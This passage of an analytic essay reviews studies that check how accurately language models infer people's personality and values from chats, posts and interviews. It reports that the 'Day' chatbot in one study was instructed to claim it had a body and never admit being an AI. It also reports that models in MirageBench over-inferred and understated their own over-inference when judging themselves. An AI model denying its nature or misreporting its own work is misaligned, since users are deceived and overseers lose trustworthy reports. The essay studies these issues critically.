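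The correction can mislead when the noise isn't independent. A user who has a miserable fortnight may answer the questionnaire gloomily and also complain to her chatbot, so her mood would push both scores in the same direction. High reliability also doesn't rule out a consistent mistake. A model that takes every question about pensions as a sign that the user values security will produce very reliable scores, because it makes the same mistake each time.

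### Agreement with people's own answers

Most studies of machine profiles use self-report as the criterion, and most score personality traits, though Yun and colleagues' study, described earlier, examined values. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), an early test of chatbots, Peters and Matz gave people's Facebook updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for Big Five scores, without training the models on examples. The scores correlated with self-reports at 0.29 on average, so they accounted for about 8% of the differences between people's self-reports. The errors were smaller for women and younger people.

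A later study, *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), used richer material. People in one sample recorded themselves saying whatever was on their minds, and those in another kept daily video diaries, with just over 160 people in all. Seven commercial models read the transcripts and answered personality questions as each person would. Their scores agreed with self-reports about as well as friends' and relatives' ratings usually do, or better. The average of the seven models' scores agreed best with self-reports, as expected from the ceiling formula, because averaging cancels some of each model's noise.

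Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, had less success with the same approach. They used interviews with 518 people, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, who talked about their previous day and then about stressful or happy experiences. GPT-5 mini's guesses were weak and inconsistent. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on data from 80% of the participants. Its scores for the rest correlated with self-reports at up to 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness, but openness remained hard to predict. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* likewise found that scoring without fine-tuning performed worst.

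The difference between these results and Wright's could come from the models, the averaging or what people talked about. It probably doesn't come from a noisy questionnaire. Zhu's participants answered only two questions per trait, which limits how closely a model's scores can agree with theirs, but the fine-tuned model reached 0.72 against the same answers.

Fine-tuning makes the criterion's weakness clearer, because the model learns how people who talk in a certain way fill in a questionnaire. If disorganised firefighters tend to describe themselves as organised, a well-trained model will describe them as organised too, and the researchers will count this as a success. Zhu's five groups may also differ in their average traits, so the model could gain accuracy just by identifying a speaker as a firefighter.

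### Why researchers look at answers two weeks apart

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, asking for their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality questionnaire, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later.

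The researchers gave a language model different amounts of this material, excluding the questions they were scoring, and asked it to answer as that person would. The figures below are from their November 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers correct | As a share of people's own consistency | Progress from the common answer to people's own consistency |
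|---|---|---|---|
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Participants repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time. If a man says that he trusts the press and two weeks later says that he doesn't, a simulation that always gives the same answer must be wrong on one of the two occasions. The raw accuracy of 72.8% therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and the participants' inconsistency, and dividing it by 79.5% roughly corrects for the inconsistency. An earlier version of the study reported the result this way, and *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) still quotes its figure of 85%. The revised version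 gives accuracy and consistency side by side.

Dividing in this way can make a poor prediction look good, because always guessing the most popular answer would score 75%. The last column therefore shows how much of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency each method closes. Demographics close almost none of the gap, and the interview closes half of it.

A simulation could in principle predict people's answers more accurately than they repeat them, because it can predict the most likely answer every time. Suppose a woman would answer "agree" to a question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a program that always predicts "agree" will be right 90% of the time.

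For traits, Park and colleagues also use Spearman's correction. The fullest simulation correlated with people's Big Five scores at 0.86, and people's two sets of scores correlated with each other at 0.95. If the simulation is perfectly repeatable, the corrected correlation is 0.86 ÷ √0.95, or 0.88, as they report.

The interviews did give the model information about individuals. With demographics alone, the simulation agreed more often with a generic simulation of no particular person (75%) than with the actual person (61%). With interviews and surveys, it agreed more often with the person (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). However, the interviews stated the answer to only about one in ten scored questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the other half, the model had to rely on its other material or on what people in general are like.

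A value profile could be right in the same way, even if the model had learned nothing about the user. The survey answers are also self-reports, so the 72.8% measures how well the model predicts what people say. It can't identify cases where the model is right about someone and she is wrong about herself.

### Comparisons with acquaintances

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) is the best-known comparison between machines and friends. It used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer predicted their scores from the pages and posts they had liked on Facebook, and friends of some of the volunteers filled in a questionnaire about them. The computer's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the self-reports, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. According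 to Stanford's business school, only spouses came close to the computer's accuracy.

The method was much simpler than a language model. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a later study that reused the predictions, describes it as a LASSO regression, which gives each Like a weight and drops Likes that don't improve the predictions. The original researchers fitted the model to nine tenths of the people, made predictions for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone.

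"More accurate" in the paper's title mostly means closer to what people said about themselves. The computer was trained on other volunteers' self-reports to predict exactly this, while the friends were only describing someone they knew. Suppose a man thinks he is easy to get along with and everybody who knows him disagrees. A friend who honestly rates him as disagreeable is scored as less accurate, while the computer is scored as more accurate if it rates him as agreeable because people with his Likes usually call themselves agreeable.

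Researchers can avoid this by using friends' ratings as the criterion, as Peters and Matz did for 68 of their Facebook users. The friends' ratings correlated on average at 0.30 with the users' self-reports and at 0.28 with GPT-4's scores. Peters and Matz take this as a sign that the model was about as accurate as a human observer. But with only 68 people, a single correlation of 0.28 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.48. The friends also answered only ten questions, two for each trait, so their ratings were probably noisy.

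*Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the University of Michigan's press release on Wright's study, opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do, but explains further down that the study didn't test AI against friends or family. The comparison is with the agreement that other researchers had found between self-reports and acquaintances' ratings, using different samples and questionnaires.

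If a friend agrees with the profile about a characteristic, someone other than the user and her chatbot can see it. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the user may tell her chatbot things that she doesn't tell her friends.

*A large-scale, gamified online assessment of first impressions* starts from the psychologist David Funder's advice to gather as many criteria as possible, including self-reports, agreement among observers and predictions of behaviour, because none is enough on its own.

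### Predicting behaviour

Youyou and colleagues also compared how well the personality scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The computer's scores did better than the friends' ratings and, for some outcomes, better than the volunteers' ratings of themselves. A result like this would be needed to show that a machine had detected something people had missed, but it has another possible explanation. Likes can contain direct information about politics or drinking, and some of that information may have influenced a score labelled "openness" or "conscientiousness". The score would then predict the outcome well without being a better measure of the trait.

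Wright and colleagues found that the models' scores predicted daily behaviour and mental health. The university's account mentions emotions, stress, social behaviour, and whether people had been diagnosed or sought treatment. The models worked from what people said about their lives, so a diary describing a dreadful week could help predict both neuroticism and stress.

The main early study of this kind on values is *Values in Words* (Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, 2015). The researchers asked 767 people online to write for six minutes about the values that guided their lives, and for another six about everything they had done in the past week. The participants also completed Schwartz's older questionnaire, the one with abstract words. A program grouped words that tended to occur together, which produced 16 themes from the essays about values and 27 from the accounts of the week. A person's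 score for a theme was the percentage of their words that belonged to it.

People who wrote about God and church tended to score high on tradition and low on self-direction, but the links between the essays and the questionnaire scores were much weaker than one would expect from two measures of the same thing. Boyd and colleagues argue that the questionnaire misses much of what people care about. One participant, Participant Z, wrote about working hard and making money honestly. Their achievement score on the questionnaire was close to average, but 4.76% of the words in their essay were work words, compared with a sample mean of 1.10%.

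But the essay is only 84 words long, so 4.76% is four words. The work theme includes "work", "hard" and "best". Participant Z used "work" and "hard" once each and "best" twice, once in the phrase "hoping for the best". Modern language models wouldn't mistake that phrase for a reference to work, but the example shows that a precise-looking percentage can be based on very little text.

Boyd and colleagues then tested both measures against the accounts of the week. The essay themes were linked to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, and the questionnaire to only 6. The researchers counted any correlation of at least 0.1 as a link, and a correlation of 0.1 explains just 1% of the differences between people. The essays had more chances to produce a link, with 16 themes against the questionnaire's ten values, but luck would account for only two or three links.

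A more serious problem, of the kind Campbell and Fiske described, is that the same people wrote both essays in the same survey. A mother may mention her children when writing about her values and again when writing about her week, which would produce a correlation whether or not family matters more to her than to other mothers. The accounts of the week are also self-reports. Boyd and colleagues found a similar pattern in the updates of 130,828 Facebook users, but they took both the value themes and the behaviour themes from the same updates. They removed words that appeared in both lists, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because people who write "faith" are also likely to write "Jesus".

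Park and colleagues have a cleaner measure of behaviour, because their participants played five economic games for real money. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much to share with another. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual choices, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
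| Average choice in the sample | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| The person, two weeks later | 0.21 |

The two-hour interview greatly improved predictions of people's survey answers, but it didn't improve predictions of these choices. The Claude simulations' errors stayed between 0.27 and 0.29 whatever material they received, about the same as always guessing the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and what values they express, but not how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake.

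This is a reason not to validate a value profile against self-report alone, since a profile can come to match what a user says about herself without getting any better at predicting what she does. The participants may still have been right about their values. The simulated players' choices were closer to maximising earnings than the real players' were, so the model may have captured what someone cared about but mispredicted how she would act on it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the error may be in the planner and not in the reward function. A generous woman may also not see a game with a stranger as an occasion for generosity.

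### Whether the evidence supports the profile

A profile can also attribute to a user something that her conversations don't support, whether or not it is true. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) call this over-inference in *The Personalization Mirage* and built MirageBench to test for it. They wrote or collected descriptions of 150 fictional users, each with 15 attributes, and gave 12 language models only three facts about each user. One user is a software engineer who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over his coffee. The models then did six tasks for each user, such as choosing a present or describing the user's home.

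Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four classes: those that restated a fact, extended a fact by one reasonable step, rested on a stereotype ("your apartment has a modern and functional design", for the engineer), or had no basis. The last two classes count as over-inference. A person who checked 400 of the claims without seeing the model's labels agreed with the model 95% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference.

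| Task | Over-inference |
|---|---|
| Describe the user's home | 57.8% |
| Write a letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 28.5% |
| Choose a birthday present | 27.0% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Newer models have since replaced most of the 12. Some of the tasks almost require invention, because a remark about a cat doesn't provide enough material for a convincing letter of recommendation. The question about stress is closest to a value profile, and about two in five claims in the answers to it went beyond the evidence. When Sun and colleagues instead asked the models to list what they could infer and explain why, the judge faulted less than 5% of the claims. So the models could often identify what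 the facts supported, but they didn't keep to it when they had something to write.

These rates measure how often the model makes claims without good reason, whether or not the claims are true. Even if the engineer does live in a modern apartment, saying so counts as over-inference because the model had too little to go on. The same test is useful when users can't judge a claim by self-report. A user who doesn't know whether she is afraid of failure can still ask what she has said that suggests it. But a well-supported claim can still be wrong, and fictional users can't be asked whether the claims about them are true.

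Unsupported claims may accumulate when a system keeps a memory. In a pilot with just two fictional users, Sun and colleagues had each model update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 15.5 to 104.5, while GPT-5.4 nano's barely grew. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed at most 5% of their entries per round. One of GPT-5.5's profiles still listed an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun". The researchers had instructed the models to keep old entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. This encouraged growth, so the differences between models are more informative than the totals.

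Sun and colleagues asked each of 12 models to classify the claims it had just made, and compared the results with an outside judge's. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but the judge put the figure at 49%, the highest. Kimi K2.5 classified 58% of its claims as over-inference, while the judge found 43%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between self-reported and judged over-inference was −0.60, though with so few models this estimate is very uncertain (interval −0.90 to +0.06). There is no sign that the models that report the least over-inference actually over-infer least, and they may just be applying a more lenient standard to their own claims.

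A model's self-assessment works better for comparing its own responses than for comparing it with other models. Sun and colleagues tested how well models could identify which of their responses contained more over-inference than usual. The models scored between 0.58 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. So a company could use a model's self-assessments to decide which of its entries to review, but not to decide which model to trust.

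People find it much harder to agree on which values a text expresses. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from X for Schwartz's 19 values, from 0 to 6, after some training. All the raters of a post about invisible disabilities thought it expressed concern for equality, and none saw tradition in it. They disagreed about humility, with some reading the post as a reminder to be humble about judging others.

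The average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was only 0.20. This measure understates agreement because most posts express few values. If two readers each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation falls slightly below zero even though they agree that the other 17 are absent. The differences between correlations are therefore more informative than their absolute size. People's ratings correlated at 0.26 with the average of the other raters and at 0.17 with GPT-4o's ratings. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the posts that people had agreed about most raised its correlation to 0.29, and also adjusting its predictions to each reader's answers to 25 calibration questions raised it to 0.33.

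Epstein and colleagues didn't ask the people who wrote the posts what they valued, so a model that does well at this task predicts what readers see in a text, which may differ from what matters to its writer. Given the results, it is also risky to validate a profile by having one or two people read the user's chats. Several readers would be better, though they could all misread the chats in the same way.

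For eight of the 19 values, including achievement, personal security and both kinds of self-direction, how strongly a reader held the value also helped to predict whether she would see it in a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their values onto what they read. If users also do this when they reread their own conversations, someone who already thinks of herself as independent will find independence there more easily than a stranger would, and may take it as confirmation that her profile is right.

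## Studies in which people review an AI's account of them

When a profile and a questionnaire disagree, the numbers don't show which is wrong. Researchers can give the person both and ask. This uncovers mistakes that no correlation would reveal, but people may also change their minds while looking at the profile, and it is hard to know what such a change means.

### A month of chatting with Day

Yun and colleagues recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional contacts and asked them to chat at least eight times with a companion called Day, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers had instructed Day to behave like a close friend, to claim that it had a body, and never to admit to being an AI. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages over 24 days, though one finished in a week and another took more than seven weeks. They also filled in the PVQ-RR,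 Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and then reviewed AI models' interpretations of their chats in a long video interview.

The interview began with a map of the topics participants had discussed, arranged around six areas of life such as work and leisure. They could click on a topic to see the messages behind it and the AI's reasoning. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate. This is a fairly easy test to pass, since participants mostly had to confirm that they had talked about something. P7 pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the AI's impression of her would come from her job.

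Next, participants read answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, had written in their name. Two of the five questions were the same for everyone, and the other three were ones the participant would ask a potential friend. Each question had four unlabelled answers, each from a different persona: one based on the participant's chats, one based on their questionnaire scores, one based on random scores, and one designed to be the participant's opposite. Participants used the questionnaire's six-point scale to rate how much each answer was like them.

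| Persona based on | Duties of the wealthy | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random scores | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| The participant's opposite | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

People liked answers based on their 19 questionnaire scores almost as much as those based on weeks of chat. The ratings covered tone as well as content, so the chat persona also had the advantage of being able to copy how participants write, which has little to do with their values. Even the random persona scored above 3 ("a little like me"). P6 gave a 6 to both one of the chat persona's answers and its supposed opposite, because he agreed with something in each. A high rating therefore shows that people could recognise themselves in an answer, but they can also do that with answers that would suit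 many others.

Finally, Gemini 2.5 Pro filled in the PVQ-RR on each participant's behalf. Participants saw two unlabelled charts, one from their own survey answers and one from the AI's, and chose the chart that represented them better. Fifteen of the 20 (75%) chose the one from their own answers. If everyone had chosen at random, 15 or more would have done so about 2% of the time. This is one of the cleaner results in the study because participants chose before they read the AI's reasons, although they had already seen the map and the personas.

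P5 was one of the five who preferred the AI's chart. She said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that she might answer more boldly another time, as the AI had. Centring wouldn't fix this, because the chart of someone who stays close to the middle will still understate the differences among her values.

### What the agreement figures mean

The AI gave exactly the participant's rating on 30.1% of the items and came within one point on 63.6%. If the AI and the participant had each rolled a die instead, their numbers would match 16.7% of the time and be within one point 44.4% of the time, because 6 of the 36 equally likely pairs match and another 10 differ by one.

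The AI did better than random guessing, but so would anyone who knew roughly how people answer. Suppose half of the participants rated "being a dependable friend" a 5, a quarter rated it a 4 and a quarter a 6. An AI that always answered 5, without reading any messages, would match half of them exactly and come within one point of the rest.

Yun and colleagues also report a statistic that takes this into account, the quadratic weighted kappa:

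kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the paired ratings ÷ average squared difference after shuffling the AI's ratings for that value)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the AI's ratings agreed no better than they would have in random order.

| Value | Within one point | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Universalism-tolerance | 76.2% | 0.19 |
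| Self-direction-thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Security-societal | 54.0% | 0.08 |

On self-direction-thought, the AI came close three quarters of the time and yet had a kappa of almost zero. Probably most participants said that forming their own ideas mattered to them, and the AI said so too, which left few differences for it to detect. Humility had fewer near misses but the best kappa of all. The median over the 19 values was 0.26. (The percentages for individual values are all multiples of 1/63. With three items per value, that fits 21 people and not 20, and Yun and colleagues don't explain why.)

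The rank correlation between participants' answers and the AI's was about 0.58. The median reliability was 0.72 for participants' answers and 0.78 for the AI's, which gives a ceiling of 0.75. Correcting for unreliability would mean dividing 0.58 by that ceiling, which gives 0.77.

But those reliabilities measure how consistently three items distinguish one person from another on a single value. The 0.58 is an aggregate across values, and the paper doesn't explain exactly how Yun and colleagues calculated it. If they pooled all the scores, some of the correlation comes from what people have in common. Most people rate caring for their friends above having power over others, so an AI that gave all 20 participants the same typical ranking would get a fairly high correlation without telling them apart.

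The medians also don't show the large differences between values. The AI's answers to the three items about wealth were so inconsistent that their reliability was −0.12, so the ceiling formula would require the square root of a negative number. A proper correction would start from each value's correlation across participants, but with only 20 people, those correlations would be very uncertain.

### How participants explained the disagreements

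After the blind choice, participants could read the AI's reason for each of its 57 ratings. The AI wrote these reasons in the first person, as if the participant were speaking.

P6, a PhD student, had rated the item about wanting his country to be secure and stable a 5. The AI gave it a 2, explaining that he didn't really think about this. The subject had never come up in his chats, and he had sent only 70 messages, fewer than any other participant. P6 read the explanation and agreed: "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

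To infer a 2 from P6's silence, the AI had to assume that he doesn't think about what he doesn't mention and doesn't value what he doesn't think about. Neither assumption is reliable, since people rarely bring up national stability when telling a friend about their day, and most people value clean water without thinking much about it until the supply fails. P6 was in a good position to say whether he thinks about his country's security, but that doesn't establish whether it matters to him.

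Yun and colleagues see this as a clear case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement. That seems plausible, though P6's original 5 may also have been a quick answer to a question he had never considered. He was willing to believe that the AI had detected something his survey answers hid. He thought his chats unintentionally revealed a wish to be rich, and that people fill in surveys in ways that make them feel better. Yet he had chosen his own chart when neither chart had a label or an explanation.

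P3 had never discussed national security with Day either, but the AI gave him a 5 on the same item, which matched his own answer. It based the score on his interest in a war strategy game, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. So not having discussed a subject counted against a participant only if the AI found no other evidence to use.

P2 realised from the AI's explanations that she had misread some survey questions about leadership, and P17 admitted that he had misunderstood some of his. Neither needed to change their view of themselves. Their survey answers disagreed with the profile because of errors in the answers used to check it, rather than errors in the profile itself.

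This explanation is too easy to give. Most survey items can be read in more than one way, and someone who likes the AI's account of her can usually find a reading that makes it correct. For example, P9 had given caring for nature a 5, and the AI gave it a 2. She thought the 2 was fair because she cares a lot but doesn't do much about it. However, the 2 was a poor answer to an item about caring, though it might have been a good answer to the questionnaire's separate item about taking part in activities to defend nature.

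P1 rejected the AI's reasoning. He had rated being wealthy a 5, and the AI rated it a 2, partly because he had mentioned eating a cheap but good kebab for lunch. He laughed and said the connection felt "super forced". His reaction shows the benefit of seeing the evidence, though it doesn't prove that his 5 was right. If the AI had written only that he enjoys simple pleasures more than money, the same guess might have sounded perceptive.

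### What came before the interview, and after it

To interpret any of these reactions, we need to know what participants believed about themselves before an AI described them. They filled in the PVQ-RR before they saw the charts, so the charts can't have influenced their answers. It is less clear whether they filled it in before the chats. Yun and colleagues describe the survey as part of the same phase as the chats, and an appendix states that participants completed it "before the toolkit's phases started", which could mean before the chats or only before the interview.

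The order matters because Day had been offering participants interpretations of themselves all along. It told one participant that they had become so good at reading what others want that they had "lost touch with" their own preferences. It suggested to another that a lifetime of supporting other people had kept them from learning to celebrate their own successes, and asked if this was why they were afraid to hear what their partner saw in them.

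Yun and colleagues write that Day's instructions didn't mention extracting values, so that values would emerge naturally. This is true of Day's basic instructions, but at the start of each session, Gemini 2.5 Pro also read the participant's earlier messages and wrote Day a plan that included a profile of them. One version of Gemini's instructions told it to look for the person's "core motivations, fears, values".

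The chats are therefore not a neutral record of what participants were like, because Gemini could later cite a participant's agreement with one of Day's remarks as evidence that the remark was right.

The interviews may also have influenced participants' answers. When the AI's score differed from a participant's own, the interviewers asked whether this revealed a blind spot in the participant's self-knowledge or a limitation of the AI. After an hour with the researchers, a participant might have felt that she ought to find at least one blind spot. Psychologists call it a demand effect when people's answers change because they guess what the researcher expects.

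Yun and colleagues don't report repeating the PVQ-RR after the interview. The questions they asked both before and after the study were about AI, not the participants. The largest shift was towards the view that chatbots help people understand their own thoughts and feelings. The only evidence that participants came to see themselves differently is what they said in the interview. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that some participants revised their views of themselves after reading the explanations, but they don't say how many, and nobody checked whether the new views lasted.

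### Counting the revisions

*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that profiles how people communicate so that an AI agent can write messages in their style. The profile covers habits such as talking a lot or making jokes, which are closer to traits than to values.

Twenty employees of one large organisation ran ASPECT on their last 90 days of meeting transcripts and work chats. OpenAI's o1 model searched this material for examples of 23 facets of communication, then used the examples to rate 92 questionnaire items from 1 to 5. The employees rated themselves on the same items before seeing the AI's ratings. They then reviewed the two sets side by side, along with the excerpts and the AI's explanations. The interface marked the larger disagreements in red.

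The two sets of ratings matched exactly on 23.8% of items and differed by 1.39 points on average. Random answers on a five-point scale would match 20% of the time and differ by 1.6 points on average. ASPECT was better at identifying which of the questionnaire's six broad dimensions of style were relatively high or low for a person. Its scores across those dimensions had an average correlation of 0.72 with the person's own.

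It was much worse at telling people apart. When Shang and colleagues compared the 20 employees on one dimension at a time, the correlations ranged from 0.48 for expressiveness to −0.03 for using charm, flattery and similar tactics to make an impression. A single overall figure, like the 0.58 from the study with Day, can't show this difference.

The researchers classified 411 reviews, each of one employee considering one facet.

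| Outcome of the review | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The employee and the AI already agreed | 141 | 34% |
| The employee rejected the AI's score | 142 | 35% |
| The employee settled on a compromise | 42 | 10% |
| The employee adopted the AI's score | 31 | 8% |
| Unclear | 55 | 13% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Shang and colleagues report 99 compromises, or 24%. The table's total of 411 is correct only if there were 42. Using 99 would raise the total to 468, more than the 460 reviews possible with 20 people and 23 facets. The researchers also warn that five to ten reviews in each category may be borderline or misclassified. If we use 42 and leave out the unclear cases, there were 215 disagreements. The employees kept their own rating in 66% of them and moved at least partly towards the AI's in 34%.

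Some employees changed their self-ratings after being reminded of what they had said or felt. One saw how much they had said in meetings and decided that the AI was right about their talkativeness. Another had forgotten some tense exchanges and, on reading them, recalled feeling uneasy at the time. Others changed their ratings because they came to understand a word differently. One had rated themselves 1 for ingratiation, taking it to mean sycophancy. The AI gave them a 4 and pointed to routine compliments, and the employee settled on 2 or 3.

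Those who rejected the AI's scores often had good reasons. The AI had misread a sarcastic remark as sentimental and attributed other people's comments to the host of a meeting. One employee's objection is harder to classify. They agreed that their messages were well structured, but said that this took effort and showed how they wanted to come across at work, not who they really were. An AI that inferred values from the same messages might conclude that the employee values order, when it may be that only their employer does.

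ASPECT also has a rule to give a low score when evidence is missing. This works well for anger, because someone whose messages contain no outbursts in three months probably doesn't have many at work. One employee who got a 1 had rated themselves 1.75. Some of the 141 agreements arose because the AI found no evidence and few people describe themselves as angry or manipulative anyway.

The rule makes less sense for things that seldom show up in writing, such as thinking carefully before speaking. It would be even worse for values, because an AI following it would conclude that users don't care about anything they haven't mentioned. Gemini's published instructions for the study with Day don't include such a rule, but Gemini reasoned this way about P6.

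Shang and colleagues describe the original agreement figures as conservative because people later moved towards some of the AI's scores. This assumes the change made people's views of themselves more accurate. If the excerpts and explanations persuaded people without improving their accuracy, agreement after the review would overstate ASPECT's accuracy, and the original figures would be the better guide.

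The researchers also ran a blind test, in which the explanations couldn't have the same effect. Each employee read three unlabelled replies to each of ten imagined work situations and ranked them by how well they matched the employee's own style. The reply based on the AI's profile came first 42.5% of the time, the reply based on no personal information 32.5%, and the reply based on the employee's self-ratings 25%.

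People might have preferred the replies based on o1's profiles just because those profiles came with excerpts from the employees' real messages, while the self-ratings came with none. The preference therefore doesn't necessarily show that o1 understood the employees better than they understood themselves.

### Inferences from people's own ChatGPT histories

The people in these two studies described themselves before they saw the AI's version, which people usually don't do in everyday use. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied a situation closer to everyday use with 18 regular ChatGPT users. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, infers things like goals, relationships and psychological traits from a person's exported chats and links each inference to the messages behind it. It shows what an AI could infer from the chats, which isn't necessarily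 what ChatGPT does infer.

Participants rated 215 of these inferences and judged 77.2% of them accurate (4 or 5 out of 5). This is a much better result than in the other studies, but it measures how often people accept a statement once they have read it, because nobody had asked these participants to describe themselves first. The inferences also weren't a random sample. Each participant picked one that stood out to them from each of six categories, and the tool added the one it ranked as most sensitive among the rest.

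In many of the mistakes, the tool treated a task as a fact about the user. One person had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool took a detail in it as a description of them. Another had brainstormed ideas for a class called "acting for business", and the tool described them as interested in acting. Users can easily catch these errors because they know why the text was there.

Participants rated 15 inferences as accurate even though they were uncomfortable with them. Such inferences tended to concern painful subjects, details of identity that could expose someone to discrimination, or unpublished research. Agreement with them deserves more weight than agreement with a compliment. Hixon and Swann's experiments suggest that people readily accept a flattering description when they have little time to think, but flattery can't explain why someone accepts an unwelcome one. The inferences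 could still be wrong, and an anxious person may be too quick to believe bad news.

### When the AI writes as "I"

P6 and the others read explanations written in their own voice. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how people react to that. In the summer of 2024, the researchers asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in a more constructive light, keeping the first person. Participants rated their own text and then the new one, on scales from 1 to 5.

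| Rating | Average change |
|---|---|
| The text fits my current self | −1.29 |
| The text fits the self I aspire to be | +0.61 |
| The text feels like my own | −1.93 |

The fall in ownership isn't surprising, since people were comparing an AI's text with one they had written minutes earlier. The study also had no control group, such as people who reread their own account. Because the researchers had asked for a more constructive story, the first row doesn't measure how well GPT-4o understood the participants.

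Unlike most of the other studies, this one separates the current self from the aspired self. One participant said that the new text made it clearer who they wanted to be. Similarly, a user who reads that she values independence may agree because she wishes it were true. A researcher who asks only whether the profile is accurate can't tell whether she agrees for that reason or because the description is true.

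Participants disagreed about the use of the first person. For some, it made the AI's suggestions feel like their own thoughts and so easier to accept. Others found it presumptuous. One said the AI was "putting words in my mouth", and objected to a sentence that committed them to embracing their unique identity, because they couldn't say it aloud with confidence. This participant might have accepted the same idea as advice, but wasn't prepared to avow it, in Moran's sense. Yun and colleagues didn't compare explanations that use "I" with explanations that use "you", so we can't tell whether P6 would have yielded so easily to an AI that used "you".

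### What a revised answer can mean

Suppose a woman rates security 5, reads that the AI rated it 2, and changes her rating to 3. She may have remembered something she had overlooked, like the employee who saw how much they talked in meetings. She may have realized that the question meant something other than she had thought, as P2 did. Or the AI's explanation may have persuaded her without improving her memory or her understanding of the question, which Yun and colleagues suspect happened to P6. These possibilities differ in what else would have changed her rating.

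| Explanation | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Corrected memory | Excerpts from her chats change her answer even if she never sees the AI's score or its reasons. Her new answer is closer to what people who know her would say. |
| Reinterpreted question | A clear definition of the item changes her answer without any profile. Her answers to items she had understood stay the same. |
| Persuasion | A fluent explanation changes her answer about as much when the AI's score is wrong as when it is right. |

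To test these predictions, researchers would first need people to answer the questionnaire twice before seeing a profile, because some answers change even without one. Park and colleagues' participants answered about a fifth of the survey questions differently after two weeks. Researchers could then randomly assign people to see only the excerpts, only the definitions, the full explanation, or a full explanation of a deliberately altered score. Everyone would answer the questionnaire again immediately afterward and again some weeks later.

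Repeating all 57 items, not just the disputed ones, would be important. P6's item about a secure and stable country has two related items, one about a strong state that can defend its citizens and one about protecting the country against threats. His answers to those should also fall if he had concluded that national security matters little to him, but they might not change if he had only conceded that he doesn't think about it much.

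The results could still be hard to interpret. A change that lasts for weeks isn't necessarily a correction, because people can go on believing something they were wrong to accept. More than one explanation can also be true at once. If an AI shows the woman three questions she asked about freelancing and leaves out 30 about her pension, it both corrects her memory and misleads her. The group that saw only excerpts would need a fair sample of their chats, chosen by someone other than the AI.

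She might also think it over and decide that security should count for less from now on. Both her earlier 5 and her 3 would then have been right when she gave them. Researchers could look for this by using Yang and colleagues' distinction and asking her separately what matters to her now and what she would like to matter.

The participants who chatted with Day saw charts with their scores reversed, but only next to the real charts and without written reasons. None of the four studies deliberately gave people a convincing explanation of a false score, so we can't tell from them how many would have believed it.

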